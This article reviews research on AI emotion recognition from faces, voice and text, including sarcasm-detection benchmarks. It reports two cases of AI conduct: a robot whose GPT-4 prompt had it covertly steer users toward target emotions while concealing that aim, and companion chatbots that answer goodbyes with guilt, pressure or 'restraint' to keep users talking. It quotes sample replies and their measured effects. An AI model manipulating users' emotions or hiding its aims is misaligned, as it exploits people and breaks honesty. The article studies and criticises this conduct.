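Users rated the robot fairly highly for understanding their emotions, giving it 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second. They had not seen SilNet's labels, and the labels had not affected the robot's replies, so the ratings reflect how the robot talked. A user could feel well understood while the software labeled them disgusted. The rise to 4.0 may be partly due to the second conversation's more cheerful aim.

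The results of a final questionnaire were more mixed. On average, users gave 3.2 out of 5, just above the midpoint, to the roughly accurate statement that the robot reacted to their words but did not perceive how they felt.

People can find an emotion reading convincing even when it contains no information about them. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about recent emotional events while watching a meter on the screen. On-screen text described the meter as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was, but it moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction. Participants' median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

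Several participants tested the meter by typing emotional words and watching it respond. One decided it had gone up at "father" because family is nice. Another blamed themselves for a poor result, writing, "I did not give it enough to work with". The study was a small, text-only pilot, and the researchers adjusted the meter between the first four participants. Still, it shows why user ratings can't replace a check on accuracy. A camera that appears to respond to a person's expression might be at least as persuasive, although Springer and colleagues did not test one.

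### The emotion the robot must not name

The robot's prompt instructed GPT-4 to evoke a chosen emotion in the user without revealing that aim. GPT-4 was to do this through its choice of words, tone and context, and by steering the conversation towards whatever was likely to trigger the emotion. It was "under no circumstances" to name the emotion, an instruction repeated at the end of the prompt. The conversation was to finish when GPT-4 believed the user had felt the emotion, or after five exchanges.

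In the first round, the target emotions were surprise (7 conversations), disgust (5), anger (3), sadness (2), happiness (2) and fear (1). The robot brought up neglect of the environment to evoke anger, emphasized the danger in the user's own story to evoke fear, and mentioned insects that feed on carrion to evoke disgust. One user said they loved insects and collected them.

The robot mostly missed these targets. It aimed for surprise, anger or fear 11 times, but users reported those feelings only three times in the whole experiment and disgust once. Five people reported attention after the first conversation and three reported sadness.

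The target emotion in the second round was always happiness. Afterwards, 12 users reported happiness, four calmness, three attention and one a neutral state. Dragut and colleagues count this as a success for the strategy, and it may be, since only two people had reported happiness after the first round. But every user had the happy conversation second, when they were used to the robot and no longer hearing about carrion. Without a comparison group that simply chatted, the experiment can't show how much of the happiness came from the instruction to evoke it.

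Users were also poor at identifying the emotion the robot was trying to evoke. When asked, they mistook ten attempts at happiness for attempts at fear, disgust or surprise, though the exact number is uncertain because the paper's counts of the targets don't all agree. The volunteers had given informed consent after a briefing on the study's objectives, and the question revealed that the robot had a target emotion before they began the second conversation. A customer would not have given that consent or been told about the target. Concealing the target makes the robot's influence harder to resist, although concealment alone doesn't make it manipulation.

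Some users withdrew when the robot forced a joke or failed to change course when they were frustrated. They answered only "yes" or "no", said they didn't know what to say, or abruptly changed the subject. Dragut and colleagues took this as a sign that the conversation felt artificial, but did not count how often it happened. Neither the face labels nor the emotion words were designed to detect this withdrawal, although one-word answers are easy to notice in a transcript.

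They suggest that the robot become more empathetic or humorous when a user's answers get short. More humour seems a poor response to someone who has just withdrawn from a forced joke. The user may also want to stop, and the robot could ask whether they do.

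## People who smile when they are frustrated

In the robot study, software put unpleasant labels on people who were only concentrating. The opposite mistake, putting a pleasant label on someone who is having a bad time, is harder to catch because a smile doesn't prompt the system to check. Two papers from the MIT Media Lab suggest that it may also be common. *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* (Hoque and Picard, 2011) compared acted and real frustration, using the face and the voice. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) then examined the smiles without sound.

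### Acting frustrated and being frustrated

The acted expressions came from 15 employees of a large company, ten men and five women. Each faced a webcam while an on-screen character called Sam asked them to describe one of their most frustrating experiences, then one of their most delightful. Sam encouraged them to show the feeling in their face and speech.

The researchers used a web form to cause real frustration. They told 27 graduate students, 22 of them men, that the purpose was to test how easy the form was to use. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, and the students read that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes, a figure the researchers had made up. The form rejected the first attempt because of the date format, which it had never specified. It rejected the second because the "About Me" answer was shorter than 500 characters. It did not let the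 students copy text from one screen to the next. After the third attempt, it showed them distorted-text puzzles that were nearly impossible to read and rejected every answer. It then asked them to look at the camera and explain why they had been slower than most people.

Afterwards, the students watched a video of a baby laughing and told the camera a funny story. The researchers dropped the frustration clips of three students who had guessed that the form was rigged, which left 24. There were 21 clips of delight, because four students couldn't think of a funny story and two said they were too frustrated to tell one. The students also rated their own frustration and delight from 1 to 10.

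Close to 90% of the employees (13 or 14 of 15) did not smile when acting frustrated. Although the students reported strong frustration, close to 90% of them smiled while complaining about the form. If that share refers to the 24 clips, it amounts to 21 or 22 clips.

Hoque and Picard suggest that the students may have smiled out of politeness because the researchers were colleagues at the same university, although each student was alone in the room. They also suggest that the students may have smiled to cope. People also smile for an audience they only imagine. Hoque and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who believed their friends were watching the same pleasant video elsewhere smiled as much as people whose friends were beside them.

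The two groups also differed in ways other than sincerity. The employees were remembering an old annoyance, while the students were describing one that had just happened, and the groups had different jobs and were filmed with different cameras. These differences mean the experiments can't show how much of the contrast came from acting. One group of mostly male MIT students is also too narrow a sample to establish how often people in general smile when frustrated. The experiments do show that nearly everyone in a group can smile when frustrated, even with nobody else in the room.

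Software classified the acted clips much more accurately than the spontaneous ones. Five standard classifiers sorted the clips into frustration, delight and neutral, using features of the face and voice averaged over each clip. The best was right 88% of the time on acted clips and 48% on spontaneous ones, and their average accuracy fell from 82% to 42%. A program that always answered "neutral" would have been right on 37.5% of the spontaneous clips.

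### The shape of a smile

Averaging over a clip discards the order in which things happen, so Hoque and colleagues looked at timing. They used silent footage of the students filling in the form or watching the baby. Many had moved out of the camera's view, which left 20 smiles from the form and 14 from the video. Software scored the strength of the smile in every frame from 0 to 100, and the researchers cut each smile into one-second pieces. They described each piece with four numbers:

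- its average strength
- how fast the strength was rising or falling
- its peak, as a fraction of the whole smile's peak
- the share of its frames that were stronger than the whole smile's average

Smiles at the baby were stronger (76 against 47 on average) and lasted longer (13.8 seconds against 7.5). In the clips of students talking to the camera, some people's delighted smiles built up gradually, while their frustrated smiles were often short spikes. The slope over the whole smile was the most useful feature for telling the two apart.

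The best classifier was right 92% of the time and identified every frustrated smile. Ten people who watched the same 34 clips without sound identified 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. Tossing a coin for each clip would identify about 50% of the frustrated smiles, so it is fairer to say the viewers were guessing than that they did worse than chance. Hoque and colleagues call the result below chance because 59% of the clips showed frustration. The viewers had no access to words, tone of voice or the screen, all of which people normally use.

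The 92% accuracy may overstate how well the classifier tells frustrated smiles from delighted ones. It needed inputs of equal length, so the researchers padded shorter smiles with zeros, and the classifier could have used the number of zeros to tell how long a smile lasted. Smiles at a long funny video may last longer than smiles at a form for reasons unrelated to mood. A simpler classifier, which averaged the four numbers over each smile and had no direct record of its length, scored 85%. All the frustrated smiles also came from one form and all the delighted ones from one video, so the software may have partly learned to tell typing from watching a video. Hoque and colleagues note that their testing method, which held back one smile at a time, can overestimate accuracy.

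A live system couldn't calculate two of the four numbers until the smile was over, because they compare each second with the whole smile. Current prototypes discard most of the smile's shape anyway. Empathic Prompting keeps only the most frequent label, and Feng's tutor keeps only the peak, which can be the same for a spike and a slow build-up.

### What a smile would tell a helpdesk

Suppose a system treats smiles as pleasure, and its user is frustrated at 20 of 100 moments. The user smiles at 90% of the frustrated moments and 40% of the others. The 90% comes from the form experiment, where it applied to whole clips, not single moments. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

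| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not frustrated | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The system misses 18 of the 20 frustrated moments. It also misreads 18 of the 50 smiles, or 36%, even if all the other smiles are happy ones. In this example, a smile makes frustration more likely. Frustration is present in 20% of all moments, 36% of those with a smile and 4% of those without.

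Even if the software measures the mouth perfectly, how often the system is wrong depends heavily on how common frustration is. People rarely contact a helpdesk when everything is going well. If 60 of the 100 moments were frustrated and the smiling rates stayed the same, there would be 54 frustrated smiles and 16 others, and the system would be wrong for about 77% of the smiles.

A tutor that mistook a frustrated smile for happiness might congratulate the student and move on to a harder problem. A helpdesk agent might mark the fault as fixed, drop the apology and ask for a rating. In Empathic Prompting, a broad smile could trigger the energetic tone meant for happy users, which is irritating after repeated failed attempts.

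In the experiment, the form repeatedly rejected the student's answers, and a count of those rejections would have been better evidence of frustration than what the camera recorded. A tutor can similarly count wrong answers and requests for the same hint. Where such a record exists, a system should give it more weight than a smile. The system can also ask a question such as "Did that solve it?", which takes the user very little effort to answer.

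### How often a feeling shows on the face

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the mismatch between face and feeling is general, not limited to frustrated people, who may smile out of politeness. The five researchers, from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, reviewed more than 1,000 findings on six emotions. They tested what they call the common view, that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness and so on, consistently enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face.

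That view requires an expression to be both reliable, meaning that it appears in most cases of the emotion, and specific, meaning that it seldom appears otherwise. An emotion detector needs both because it infers the emotion from the face. In the example above, smiles are a reliable sign of frustration, appearing in 18 of 20 cases, but not a specific one, because they also appear in 32 moments without frustration.

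The main evidence on reliability is a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 76 studies covering 4,487 people. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. Barrett and colleagues count 20% to 40% as weak evidence and 70% or more as strong. Popular accounts usually give a figure for scowling in anger, which Barrett puts at "approximately 25%" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The text of the review gives only the average and range. A detector that relied on the predicted expression would miss more than three in five episodes of even the most reliable emotion, no matter how accurately it identified expressions.

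The review by Barrett and colleagues has less evidence on specificity than its reputation suggests. Most studies never reported how often people made the expression without having the emotion, so the review mostly lists specificity as "unknown". One of its examples is the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners (AU6 with AU12) and which many people regard as the mark of real happiness. In two studies of winning judo fighters, interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than self-reported happiness did. In one of them, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all during a social interaction.

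Many researchers disagree with the review's conclusion. In a 2016 survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 80% of the 149 emotion scientists who responded believed there was compelling evidence for universal signals of some emotions in the face or voice. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found that smiling was closely linked to amusement in several studies, but less closely to other positive emotions.

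The two sides have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same numbers. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between emotions and their complete predicted expressions, or 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was 0.30. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in social and personality psychology.

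Both descriptions can be right. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that feelings and faces are connected. But it means that one accounts for 9% of the variation in the other (0.30 squared), which is very little for a program that has to decide how one user feels. The reply defends a theory of emotion rather than emotion detectors.

### Forty-five thousand reactions

The largest study on the other side is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). Its first listed affiliation is Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading technology. People watched short clips of births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes and other events, recorded themselves on a webcam, and chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt. The study used only the face, and it collected 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 clips, mostly from North America,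 Europe and Japan.

Human raters and a neural network described each recorded face without information about the clip that had caused the reaction. A statistical model then used these descriptions to predict what viewers of that clip had reported feeling. Viewers reported at least 21 distinct kinds of feeling, and at least 12 of these could be told apart from their faces, twice as many as the traditional six.

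The accuracy depended on how many faces the model had to work with. These are correlations between predicted feelings and the average viewer's report:

| | One person's recording | Average of many people's faces |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Japan | 0.14 | 0.80 |

People react to the same clip in very different ways, but averaging across people removes most of those differences. One American's reaction captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the typical American reaction. By the paper's formula, the average of 20 people would capture about 77%. If a few dozen viewers grimace at a film scene, a studio can be fairly confident that the scene disgusts people. A chatbot has only one user's reaction to a given moment, so it can't average across people.

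The 0.26 measures how well one person's face predicts the average viewer's feelings, but a chatbot tutoring a student has to judge that student's feelings. Cowen and colleagues also compared people's faces with their own reports of what they felt. About 70% of what the face could explain was particular to the individual and not shared with other viewers of the same clip, so a person's face does carry some information about what that person feels. They could not tell how accurate such readings would be, because they had no measure of how consistently people reported their feelings.

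Cowen's instructions probably made participants more expressive. During the task, participants read "Use your face expressively" and a request to react so that others would understand their feelings. The researchers added this after people in early trials said they had been suppressing their reactions. The recordings therefore fall somewhere between posed and spontaneous expressions. A student who hides embarrassment from a tutor is suppressing a reaction, which the instructions discouraged.

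Cowen's results support a weak guess about what one person feels at one moment, which a system should treat as tentative and combine with other evidence. Barrett's review supports even less. On its account, a system can record that the lip corners rose, but it can't work out the chance that this person is happy without knowing how often they smile in other states. The two sides disagree about what emotions are, but neither gives a developer grounds for telling a user what they feel from a single expression.

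A system might distinguish frustrated smiles from delighted ones more accurately if it learned each person's habits. In the form experiment, a few students' smiles differed clearly in strength between frustration and delight, but the difference disappeared in the average across everyone. Barrett and colleagues recommend studying individuals in depth across many situations, looking at their voice, posture and surroundings as well as their face. To do this, a commercial system would have to collect months of emotional data about each user and regularly ask them how they feel.

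### What current models' scores leave out

Newer models still have this problem, because it comes from the labels as well as the software. Most of the multimodal models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored well on happiness, but annotators may also mislabel a frustrated student's smile as "happy". A model could therefore score very well on happiness while missing nearly every frustrated smile.

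Posed photographs make this worse, since people posing frustration tend not to smile. They also make the software's basic measurements look more accurate than they are. Barrett and colleagues report that programs that detect action units agreed with human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83% and the F1 score below 0.65. Those programs are old now, but the gap between laboratory and everyday performance is a reason to check what kind of faces were used to produce any newer score.

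Even professional actors do not portray each emotion with a single expression. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenes, such as a biker who comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately reliable and specific expressions. One group of similar faces had raised cheeks, tightened eyelids and raised lip corners, but the scenes evoked happiness, interest, pride or surprise. People also judged the same face differently once they had read the scene, which is relevant to any system that gives a language model a picture without the conversation. The study used still photographs, which can't show timing. Barrett was also an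 author of this study.

### Whose faces the software misreads

In Cowen's study, a model trained on American faces and reports failed on Japanese viewers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with their feelings, which is no better than guessing, while a model trained in Japan reached 0.80. The loss was smaller for American viewers, where the correlation fell from 0.70 with the American model to 0.54 with the Japanese one.

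The main cause was the size of the movements. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in the North American and European recordings than in the Japanese ones. When the researchers rescaled each country's scores to the same average and spread, the American model's correlation with Japanese feelings rose from 0.01 to 0.67. Cowen and colleagues conclude that expressions mean much the same in both places but that people show them more or less strongly. The Japanese results come from only 61 people, a small sample for claims about a whole country, though each person reacted to 274 clips on average.

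Differences in how much people's faces move matter for any system with fixed thresholds. Feng's tutor corrects for each student's resting face but does not rescale movements away from it. A delighted student with small expressions could still fall below the cut-off for "slightly smiles", and the tutor's prompt would not mention a smile. Rescaling by nationality would be crude, since people within a country differ greatly. Rescaling by person is better but requires enough footage of that person in different moods.

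Facial expressions may differ more in meaning between societies that have less in common. In their review, Barrett and colleagues describe studies in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea took the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the universal sign of fear, for a threat to attack. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, matched faces to emotional stories better than chance only when choosing between something pleasant and something unpleasant. These studies tested how people read posed faces. When the review was published, Barrett and colleagues had found no study that measured the spontaneous expressions of people in such remote societies during emotional events.

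Race and culture are separate questions, because software may treat people of different races differently even when they share a culture. Cowen and colleagues checked their descriptions of faces for racial bias and reported none. That is reassuring about their data, but it does not apply to another company's software, because such errors can depend on the training images, as they did with older people's faces.

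The papers on frustrated smiles discuss autistic people as readers of faces. Some autistic people learn in therapy that raised cheeks and lip corners mean delight. Hoque and Picard note that anyone following this rule would misjudge four of the eight smiling photographs in their paper, because those four show students who reported strong frustration. They warn that trying to share a frustrated colleague's "happiness" could cause real trouble at work. Twelve other people who tried to sort the same photographs got no more than four of the eight right. The papers did not test how well software reads autistic people's own faces, and this can't be inferred from average accuracy for other users. To find out, a developer would have to recruit autistic users, ask them what they feel, and report their results separately.

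## Sarcasm in the words, the voice and the face

A sarcastic speaker means something different from the literal meaning of their words, usually the opposite. Some speakers signal this with a flat voice or an eye-roll. Others keep a straight face, and the listener has to infer the sarcasm from the situation or from shared history. Only someone who knows that the latecomer is always late can tell that "Nice and early, as always" is sarcastic, and a system can't get that knowledge from a camera.

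The voice is also an unreliable marker of sarcasm. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of English in which sarcastic speakers lowered their pitch and others in which they raised it. The most consistent sign across languages is that sarcastic remarks take longer to say.

### "Great, it crashed again"

Suppose a user says this with a smile to a support assistant that reads words and faces but ignores tone of voice. One program rates the wording, gives a lot of weight to "great", and puts the chance that the user is pleased at 70%. Another program detects the smile and puts it at 80%. These numbers are invented, and both programs assume that pleased and displeased users are equally common. A simple way to combine the two estimates is to multiply the odds:

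odds that the user is pleased = (70/30) × (80/20) = 9.3 to 1, or about 90%

Both programs are wrong, and together they make the assistant more confident than either would alone. Multiplying the odds is justified only if the two signals are independent. Here they aren't, because the user is jokingly pretending to be pleased, and both the word and the smile are part of the act. Empathic Prompting has the model ask about a mismatch between face and words, but that rule wouldn't help here because the two match.

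Knowing about the crash would help. If only one user in 20 is pleased just after a crash, the odds that the user is pleased start at 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, and the same word and smile raise the chance to only about 33%.

A current language model would probably do better than the word-rating program, because it has learned from many complaints in which "great" comes just before bad news. But if a developer adds the label "happiness" to the prompt, the label could turn the model's correct reading into a wrong one. And if the user says only "Great, thanks", the words alone give very little evidence of whether the user is being sarcastic.

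### What people can tell from silent video

In *MuSAG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) measured how much each channel reveals about sarcasm. They picked short statements from four satirical shows on German public television, some that seemed sarcastic and some that clearly weren't. Three people watched and listened to each statement, and the majority decided its label. The dataset has 214 statements, 120 of them sarcastic, and lasts 33 minutes. Annotators also judged statements from the transcript, the sound or the silent video alone, and nobody judged the same statement in more than one form.

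The table covers the 155 statements on which all three viewers agreed. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over sarcastic and sincere statements. Random guessing scored 49.

| Available evidence | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 86.1 | 87.8 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Sound | 87.9 | 66.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Silent video | 68.6 | 59.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Sound and video | 100 (by definition) | 79.6 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

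The paper's text gives the model's score on silent video as 58.5, a difference too small to matter. With either score, the model did only modestly better than guessing.

People did better, so silent video carries some information about sarcasm. But they were wrong about a third of the time, even though they were watching professional performers in a language they knew well. The face alone is therefore a poor basis for overruling what someone has said. A system could reasonably treat it as a reason to doubt the words, but would need other evidence to decide whether they were sarcastic.

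Scott and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on sound. However, a recording contains the words as well as the tone, and people scored only 1.8 points lower with the transcript, a difference of about three statements. Satirists write their jokes to work as text, so these clips may understate how much tone matters in a remark like "Great, thanks".

The model's 21-point deficit on sound is more striking, because the recording contained the same words as the transcript. On all 214 statements, Gemini scored 81.7 from the transcript and 67.0 from the sound. With both, it scored 86.9. Adding the video lowered its score to 83.4, though this may not hold for other models.

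Adding context caused a bigger problem. When the researchers included up to 15 seconds of material around each statement, every model they tried fell to about the level of guessing or below. Qwen3-8B dropped from 83.3 to 45.6 on transcripts. The researchers suspect that the models failed to identify which sentence to judge, even though the prompt specified it. A chat system may have less trouble with this because it marks each turn clearly, but it would still need the earlier conversation to recognise many sarcastic remarks.

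### Sound finds missed sarcasm and raises false alarms

In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used clips from English-language sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. In one experiment, large models converted the words, sound and video into numerical features, and a small classifier learned to detect sarcasm from them. Adding video to words and sound raised the F1 score from 70.3 to 73.3 in English and from 73.5 to 74.7 in Chinese. Each gain is roughly five test clips, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. In Chinese, sound alone scored 75.3, higher than all three combined.

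They also gave the clips to a general model, Qwen2.5-Omni, without training it on sarcasm. The table shows what changed when the model received sound or video as well as the transcript.

| Added to the transcript | Missed sarcasm fixed | False alarms fixed | New false alarms | New misses | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, English (181 clips) | 23 | 1 | 11 | 2 | +11 |
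| Sound, Chinese (406 clips) | 34 | 0 | 43 | 0 | −9 |
| Video, English (181 clips) | 14 | 5 | 8 | 6 | +5 |
| Video, Chinese (406 clips) | 11 | 6 | 22 | 7 | −12 |

Sound made the model more likely to label a remark sarcastic, so it caught more real sarcasm but also mislabeled more sincere remarks. None of the net changes was statistically significant, but the shift from misses to false alarms on the Chinese clips was. The video results are weak evidence about faces in motion, because the model received only sampled frames. Sampling can miss an eye-roll that falls between two frames, and it would also lose the timing that separated frustrated smiles from delighted ones.

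Chen and colleagues found what triggers some of the false alarms. Using the same kinds of clips, with words and sound but no video, they took sincere remarks that two Qwen models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by about 9% and lengthened some of the pauses. The models then labelled between 34% and 61% of the altered English clips as sarcastic. Yet the sarcastic speakers in these sitcoms had lower voices on average than the sincere ones. The models seem to have learned a stereotype of expressive speech, which might well fit a user who is excited or who hesitates in a second language.

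An expressive face could cause the same kind of error. Li, Gao and colleagues suggest that models may mistake striking visual behaviour for sarcasm even when the words are sincere, but they didn't test this by altering faces.

### The scores of 2026

Training on sarcasm helps models detect it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SarcasmReasoner*, trained a fairly small model to describe the evidence in the words, voice and picture before giving an answer. It scored 72.1 on the English clips and 77.1 on the Chinese ones. Without this training, the same model scored 54.6 and 52.2, and a larger general model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 63.1 and 64.5. But an older kind of classifier trained on the same clips reached 70.1 and 73.7, so much of the benefit comes from the sarcastic examples themselves.

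Models can also cite evidence that isn't in the clip, such as an eye-roll that never happened. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded their model for descriptions that matched the clip. On English clips, human judges preferred this model's account of the visual evidence to that of a version trained without the reward in 55% of comparisons, and preferred the other version's account in 14%. The rewarded model also had more false alarms, and a model can describe a smile accurately but still misinterpret it.

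*MuVaC* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, 83.2 on the English clips and 88.0 on an earlier, smaller set of 690 clips. Removing the features that described faces and postures lowered the score on the smaller set by 5.3 points, which is the best evidence here that the face can help. It lowered the score on the larger set by only 1.0 point.

But the 88.0 comes from a test in which the same characters could appear in both the training and test data. When Guo and colleagues trained the system on other shows and tested it on *Friends*, the score fell to 74.7. The lower score is more relevant to a product, because new users won't be in the training data.

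General models have improved as well. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 74.7 in English and 77.0 in Chinese in at least one of their conditions. It did about as well as SarcasmReasoner without special training, although the two papers tested different selections of clips. Gemini still produced false alarms, and adding sound to the transcript increased their rate by 13 percentage points in English and almost 5 in Chinese. The altered pitch and pauses also caused errors, but less often than with the Qwen models, in at most 17% of cases.

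Google has since released newer models, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can do with words and sound, and they don't cover faces. Evidence from 2026 on pictures is less encouraging, at least for models that anyone can download. *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 social-media videos with a hidden joke or point and had models explain them. The best open model's explanation matched the human one for 61% of the videos, compared with 99.7% for a human baseline. The models did worse on videos whose meaning depended on the picture, but a human annotator did not. Many of these jokes depend on captions, props or editing, so the result concerns visual understanding in general more than facial expressions.

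### Jokes written for an audience

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people performing. Comedians time their delivery so that the audience gets the joke, which someone muttering at a frozen laptop has no reason to do. Chen and colleagues know of no comparable collection of everyday conversation with sound and sarcasm labels. The sitcom and stand-up recordings also contain audience laughter, which can reveal where the jokes are. When the researchers cleaned laughter and noise from the recordings, models using sound alone generally scored lower, most of all in English, because they missed more sarcasm. The cleaning may also have damaged the voices, so it's hard to tell how much the laughter had helped.

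These collections are also about half sarcastic, presumably a higher share than in ordinary conversation. Suppose a detector catches 80% of sarcastic remarks and wrongly flags 20% of sincere ones. If half of 1,000 remarks are sarcastic, 400 of its 500 flags are correct. If only 50 are sarcastic, 40 of its 230 flags are correct, or 17%. A deployed system would have to flag far fewer sincere remarks, and it would then miss more of the sarcastic ones.

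A system that correctly detects sarcasm can avoid taking the words literally, but it can't infer the user's mood from the sarcasm alone, because people are sarcastic when they are furious and also when they are enjoying themselves. *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (2026) argues for labelling the outward expression, the conflict between channels and the underlying feeling separately. In *Words Speak Louder?* (2026), people judged each clip from the transcript, then from the muted video, then in full, and said which channel had decided their judgement and how ambiguous the clip was. Their answers allow a fairer test of whether a system should have been confident, although some of the clips are from the same sitcoms.

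### Asking the user

When the signals conflict, the system can ask the user instead of guessing. This is much better than acting on a doubtful reading, but it solves less than it appears to.

The system first has to notice the conflict. In the crash example, the word and the smile agreed, so the system would have had no reason to ask a question unless it compared both with the crash itself. It may also make sense to have a separate program detect conflicts. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) found that conflict between words and voice made a text-generating model worse at recognising emotions but could improve a classifier that used the same emotion scores. That study concerned speech, and it is an open question whether conflicts between face and words can be used in a similar way.

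Asking users what they meant also has drawbacks. A system that used the invented detector above and asked about every flagged remark would ask 230 questions in 1,000 remarks, and 190 of them would go to people who had meant what they said. Someone who has just lost an hour's work would probably dislike being asked whether they were being sarcastic. They may reply with more sarcasm, such as "No, I'm thrilled", which the system would also have to interpret, or they may politely say they are fine. None of these experiments tested how people respond to such questions.

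The assistant should usually ask about the problem rather than the feeling. After "Great, it crashed again", it could ask whether the program failed at the same step as last time, and offer to recover the file. That reply suits both an annoyed user and a tester who is delighted to have reproduced the bug, and it doesn't require a camera.

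## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner, often reply to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. Software can recognise a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" without a camera. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected replies to goodbyes from six apps that worked from typed text and did not read faces, and then tested the manipulative replies on about 3,450 people.

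According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), two of the six apps, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users, and De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

### Twelve hundred goodbyes

An app can react to a goodbye only if users say one instead of closing the window. De Freitas and colleagues searched existing conversations for 60 parting phrases, including abbreviations such as "gtg". They found at least one phrase in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. In very long conversations, the share passed 50%. They conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. But because they searched whole conversations, some of the rise comes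 from longer ones having more chances to contain a match.

For the main test, GPT-4o played the user. It made small talk with a companion for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a fixed list. They saved the reply and started again with a new account or a fresh conversation, so earlier chats couldn't influence the next one. They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

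PolyBuzz's companions used at least one manipulative tactic in 59.0% of replies, Talkie's in 57.0%, Replika's in 31.0%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish's never used one, and the paper's average of 37.4% leaves Flourish out. Including it would lower the average to 31.2%. The researchers sorted the tactics into six types. The example of an ignored goodbye is invented, and the other examples come from the apps.

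| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressing the user for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
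| Physical or coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot asks another question about the user's holiday | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

The most common tactic is the most debatable example of manipulation, because the simulated user left abruptly after four exchanges and a human friend might well have said "You're leaving already?" too. Excluding every reply that contained this tactic, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps contained another one.

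It is less clear who is responsible for the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises characters that its users have created. A possessive reply may therefore come from a character that a user wrote to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from the developers' instructions or from how they trained the models. None of Flourish's 200 replies tried to keep the user from leaving, so companion apps do not have to behave this way.

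### How long people stayed

In the first experiment on users, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4 to resemble a companion. They then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics. The researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

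| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people significantly longer than the plain farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out line. The increase is so large because people who received a plain farewell sent almost no messages. The same line added 82 seconds to the conversation.

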